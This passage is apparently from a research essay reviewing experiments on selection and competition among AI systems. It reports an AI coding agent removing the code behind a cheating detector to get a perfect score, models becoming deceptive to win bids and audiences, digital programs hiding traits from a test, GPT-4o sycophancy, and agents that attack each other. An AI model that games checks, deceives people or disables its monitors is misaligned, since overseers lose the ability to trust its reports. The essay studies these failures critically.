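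Efforts to remove escaped copies could then speed up their evolution. Suppose that 99% of the copies are easy to find and 1% are elusive, and that each clean-up removes 90% of the first group but only half of the second. If no copies multiply in between, after three clean-ups only about one in 450 of the original copies will be left, but more than half of the survivors will be elusive. A fourth clean-up might remove the rest. If the survivors multiply first, the new population will be much harder to remove than the original one.

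In this example, people have lost control of some AIs before selection begins. Selection explains only how a small escape that people could have contained might grow into a large one that they can't. Competition has a clearer role here than in a story where the first AI to escape is already powerful enough to take over.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that very intelligent AIs would remain subject to blind evolution even then, because such AIs could plan their own improvements and decide which traits to keep. This is plausible for one AI, or for several that coordinate. But rivals can each plan carefully and still be unable to control the overall result, as competing companies often are. In Bostrom's scenario, competition threatened what the uploads valued even though they were intelligent.

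## What happens when AI systems are made to compete?

Mathematical models can show when competition would favour selfish AI systems, but only experiments can test whether real systems behave that way. Since 2024, researchers have made language models compete for customers, contracts, money and energy. Most of these contests lasted only a few rounds. Researchers have also run much longer contests, but with far simpler programs.

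### Programs that played dead

*Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) describes Avida, a computer world where small programs copy themselves and compete for limited memory and processor time. Copying errors make the programs vary. Programs that carry out certain calculations get to run faster, so they multiply faster.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop a population of programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how the programs coped with harmful mutations, and faster copying would have made the results harder to interpret. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

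Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying, which let them pass the test. Ofria replaced the fixed inputs with random ones like those in the main environment. This helped, but programs then evolved that did the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and those that passed multiplied faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

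Ofria acted as a breeder, and his test favoured programs that hid the trait he wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI which pretends to be docile to protect itself must already be selfish, but these programs evolved a pretence without wanting anything. However, the programs copied themselves, so faster copying was always an advantage outside the test. When a company decides which models to copy, that constant pressure is absent unless customers or rivals create it.

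Competition has also rewarded programs for crashing their opponents. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program had evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The program had no information about its opponents' memory, but evolution kept the move because it won games.

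### Training models to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become less honest when researchers train them to win over an audience. The title alludes to Alexander's essay. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The procedure had four steps:

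1. The model writes two versions of a message, with instructions to stay truthful.
2. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, choose the version they prefer.
3. El and Zou train the model on the version that most of them chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the audience thought of each version.
4. The trained model competes with the original on new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checks the messages for false or harmful content.

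The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
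| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also found increases in populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Some of the false claims were minor. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, or about one extra misleading pitch in 300. El and Zou's abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misleading pitches by only 5.7%.

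Dishonesty and success were also less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading, but their win rate hardly rose, while Llama's social media posts won more often and became more accurate. The main comparison is with the untrained model, so it cannot separate the effect of the audience's choices from that of training a model on its own writing.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the persuasion works outside the simulation, but not that the false claims caused it. El and Zou selected messages, not models, and trained each model only once. Their experiment therefore shows how market feedback can change a model's honesty, but it doesn't test how dishonest models might displace honest ones over generations.

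In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead let models revise their own strategies. Two AI agents bid for a contract, each with private information about its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who knows the truth. After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its instructions. Ying and colleagues tried this with six models in 50 business scenarios.

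When the instructions did not mention deception, the models won 2% to 10% of contracts before revising their instructions and 20% to 48% afterwards. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its statements containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. The models already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before the revision, and did so in 90% to 98% afterwards. Such a small rise can hardly account for the extra wins, so the models probably also became more persuasive in other ways or lied more skilfully.

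Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that rivals cannot displace once most of the population has adopted it. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the agents revised their instructions only once and no population of honest and dishonest agents competed over time.

They also report that agents guided towards honesty could win, but had to argue more intensely to do so. Gemini won every contract this way. However, intensity was measured as the number of deceptive claims per session, which was higher for Gemini and Kimi with honesty guidance (over five) than without it (about 3.7). Those agents seem to have made more false claims in fewer statements, so their success is weak evidence of how well an honest bidder would do.

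### A market that bankrupts its agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment closest to natural selection among language models. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differ only in their standing instructions. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance falls below zero disappears. Its replacement gets a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

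Pilgrim and colleagues set up two markets. One fines an agent 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent must be right 80% of the time to break even. The other has no fine for mistakes but charges one unit for every token, or fragment of text, the agent writes, so an agent must answer in 100 tokens or fewer to break even. At the starting average of 309 tokens, it would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

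| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fines mistakes | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Market that charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| No market, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 383 |

The agents could not have planned to cheat, because nobody told them how payment worked and they had no memory and received no feedback. In the market that charged for tokens, selection favoured instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Agents that skip their working save tokens but make more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

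In the control condition, which had no market, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two randomly chosen agents per round, so success had no effect on which instructions spread. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs, this rise could be due to chance, or it could be because rewording tends to make instructions more thorough. In the Price equation, the second explanation would be a change in transmission. Such a change might account for about half the improvement in the market that fined mistakes, but it would make the collapse in the other market more striking, because selection would have had to overcome it.

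Pilgrim and colleagues compare the agents that gave cheap, useless answers with Hendrycks's selfish AIs. The comparison fits Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness, since the agents' instructions spread at the customers' expense, but it depends on customers who pay for wrong answers indefinitely. When the market penalized mistakes, the same process produced agents that served people well. The experiment therefore supports Hendrycks where people cannot check the work, and Cowen where they can. It did not test self-preservation, because the agents could avoid bankruptcy only by answering the problem.

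### Cooperation over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes a game in which language models can build trust. Twelve agents start with ten units each. In every round they form pairs, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives twice the amount given. No two agents meet more than once, so a donor cannot expect the recipient to repay it. But donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, along with up to two earlier donations in the chain, so an agent can earn a good reputation by giving.

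Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations of each model for ten generations. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again.

The results depended on the model. Cooperation rose in three of the five populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell in all five populations of GPT-4o, though only slightly in absolute terms, and the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were inconsistent. Small differences at the start may have had a large effect. In the three Claude populations where cooperation rose, agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their units in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

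Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish a recipient by giving up one unit for every two they took away. This helped Claude, whose agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14% and ended up much poorer. The same rule can therefore help some AIs cooperate and damage cooperation among others.

It is less clear that selection caused the cooperation. In Claude's best run, the surviving agents were more generous than the others in six of the ten generations. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so generosity might have risen even if survival had been random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, and Pilgrim and colleagues added their control partly to address it. The agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

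Cooperation among AIs does not always help people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing rival firms might agree to raise prices. Customers would then be better off if the agents trusted each other less. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Yingtao Tian found in 2026 that pairs of agents could agree to raise prices after another language model had repeatedly improved the strategic advice they received.

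### A fight over energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, kill one another for it, or reproduce. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and an agent died when its energy ran out. The design comes from Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents competed for sugar.

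In the harshest test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy in sight. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models, including both versions of Claude, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials and that GPT-4o attacked in five of them.

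Masumori and Ikegami did not tell agents to survive, but they did tell them that they could "attack and kill" others for their energy. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. They take this as a sign that its aggression reflected a survival instinct rather than strategic play, but it could equally mean that the model was following cues about what kind of story it was in. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the extra sentence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking.

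In another test, agents had to fetch treasure. GPT-4o did so in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path crossed a poisonous area and the instructions warned that the poison would kill it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. An agent might turn back because it values survival for its own sake, or because it expects to die before it can finish the task. As with the shutdown tests on single models, the behaviour alone does not show which reason applies.

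Agents on the grid could reproduce, and in one run with plenty of energy, a population of GPT-4o mini agents grew exponentially. But parents and offspring ran the same model with the same general instructions. An unusually aggressive agent had no reliable way to pass on its aggression, so there was almost no heritable variation for selection to act on. The experiment therefore shows tendencies the models already had rather than tendencies produced by competition.

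### Evolution as an engineering method

Engineers also use selection deliberately. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent, consisting of a language model and the program that gives it tools and organises its work. The language model stayed fixed, but the agent could rewrite the rest of its own code. In each round, the system:

1. picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring;
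2. has the parent study records of its own performance and suggest an improvement;
3. has the parent write the improvement into a copy of its code;
4. tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were mundane, such as a tool that could edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. The changes also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, they raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%.

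Keeping the archive helped the system improve. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their parents before a later change raised the score. A version of the system that always modified its latest agent made less progress, because one bad change held back every agent after it.

Zhang and colleagues then used the same method to fix a fault in the language model. When it had a lot of text to read, it sometimes wrote that a test had passed when it had not run one. To detect this, they had the program add markers to its records whenever the agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool's output. An agent could score up to 2 points for not faking tool use and for using its tools properly.

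One agent scored 1.67 with genuine improvements. Another, after only two modifications in its line of descent, removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, so the agent got a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see that code.

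Cheating only gave the agent a better chance of becoming a parent. That is enough for selection to spread the trick, because the system favours high-scoring agents as parents and offspring inherit their parents' code. People could still discover the cheating by reading the code changes, which the archive records. This would be harder if the changes were in a network's weights.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an older case in which researchers were evolving programs to produce output that matched the correct answers in a set of files. One program deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, it and all its competitors then received perfect scores. The deletion was not selfish in the evolutionary sense, since it helped the program's rivals as much as itself. A badly designed score can therefore reward useless behaviour without favouring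 the individual responsible.

Later systems have changed both how they choose parents and what agents can modify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of all its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change the rules for choosing parents. If agents could rewrite those rules, they could gain offspring by changing what counted as success, and people would lose some control over which agents reproduce.

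### GPT-4o and its admirers

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a rare case in which users' preferences affected both a model's behaviour and its survival. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

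The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before release, but the company went ahead because trials with users went well. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

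This case is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that an AI system can please people without serving them well. It also shows that people can reverse a change quickly when they notice it. The flattery was obvious enough that users complained within days. A subtler fault that users enjoyed might have lasted much longer.

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5. Users objected strongly, and the company restored it for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports. Some users had become attached to its agreeable style. OpenAI had already removed the April update by then, but GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people even without it.

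The episode resembles Hendrycks's example of a charming chatbot whose users will not let anyone delete it. Users opposed GPT-4o's withdrawal, so the model did not have to resist it. Their reasons included attachment to the model, but OpenAI (2026) said that some users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

The reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions as the date approached. Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users' attachment delayed the removal, but OpenAI still made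 the decision. Attachment might have more effect if a larger share of users felt it, or if removing the model disrupted essential services.

### Did any of these AIs gain resources for themselves?

For the loss-of-control argument to hold, a bad trait that wins a contest must also persist from one generation to the next, and the AIs must at some point gain resources that people cannot easily take back. The table compares the experiments on these points.

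| Experiment | What successors inherited | Length | What brought success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida | Program code | Thousands of generations | Copying faster |
| Sales, elections and social media | Weights of a trained model | One round of training | Pleasing an audience |
| Bidding for contracts | Revised instructions | One revision | Convincing a client |
| Arithmetic market | Reworded instructions | 25 rounds | Staying solvent |
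| Donor game | Survivors' strategies | 10 generations | Accumulating units |
| Energy grid | The same model and general instructions | Up to 1,000 steps | Surviving and reproducing |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code around a fixed model | 80 to 150 rounds | Scoring well on tests |

Deception or poor work that raised the score appeared more often than growing self-interest. It worked best when the scorer could not detect it, as with Ofria's first test, the client in the bidding experiment and the detector that the coding agent disabled. In the arithmetic market, punishing mistakes was enough to reverse the result. None of the language-model experiments showed selection making self-preservation more common. Some models in the energy-grid experiment tried to preserve themselves, but they did so from the start.

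Avida comes closest to letting programs acquire resources for themselves over many generations. *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?* describes a population of 5,000 programs that ran for 14,000 generations in an environment where success depended only on efficient copying. In the experiments described in *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), programs that performed any of nine logical operations earned a faster processor, which let them multiply faster. This is partly similar to Hinton's two chatbots, since success brings computing power that leads to more success.

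But a faster processor does not make an Avida program better at reasoning, and people choose which calculations earn a program that speed. The language-model agents could reason far better, but the money or energy they won did not get them a more capable model. So none of these experiments tested the feedback central to Hinton's argument.
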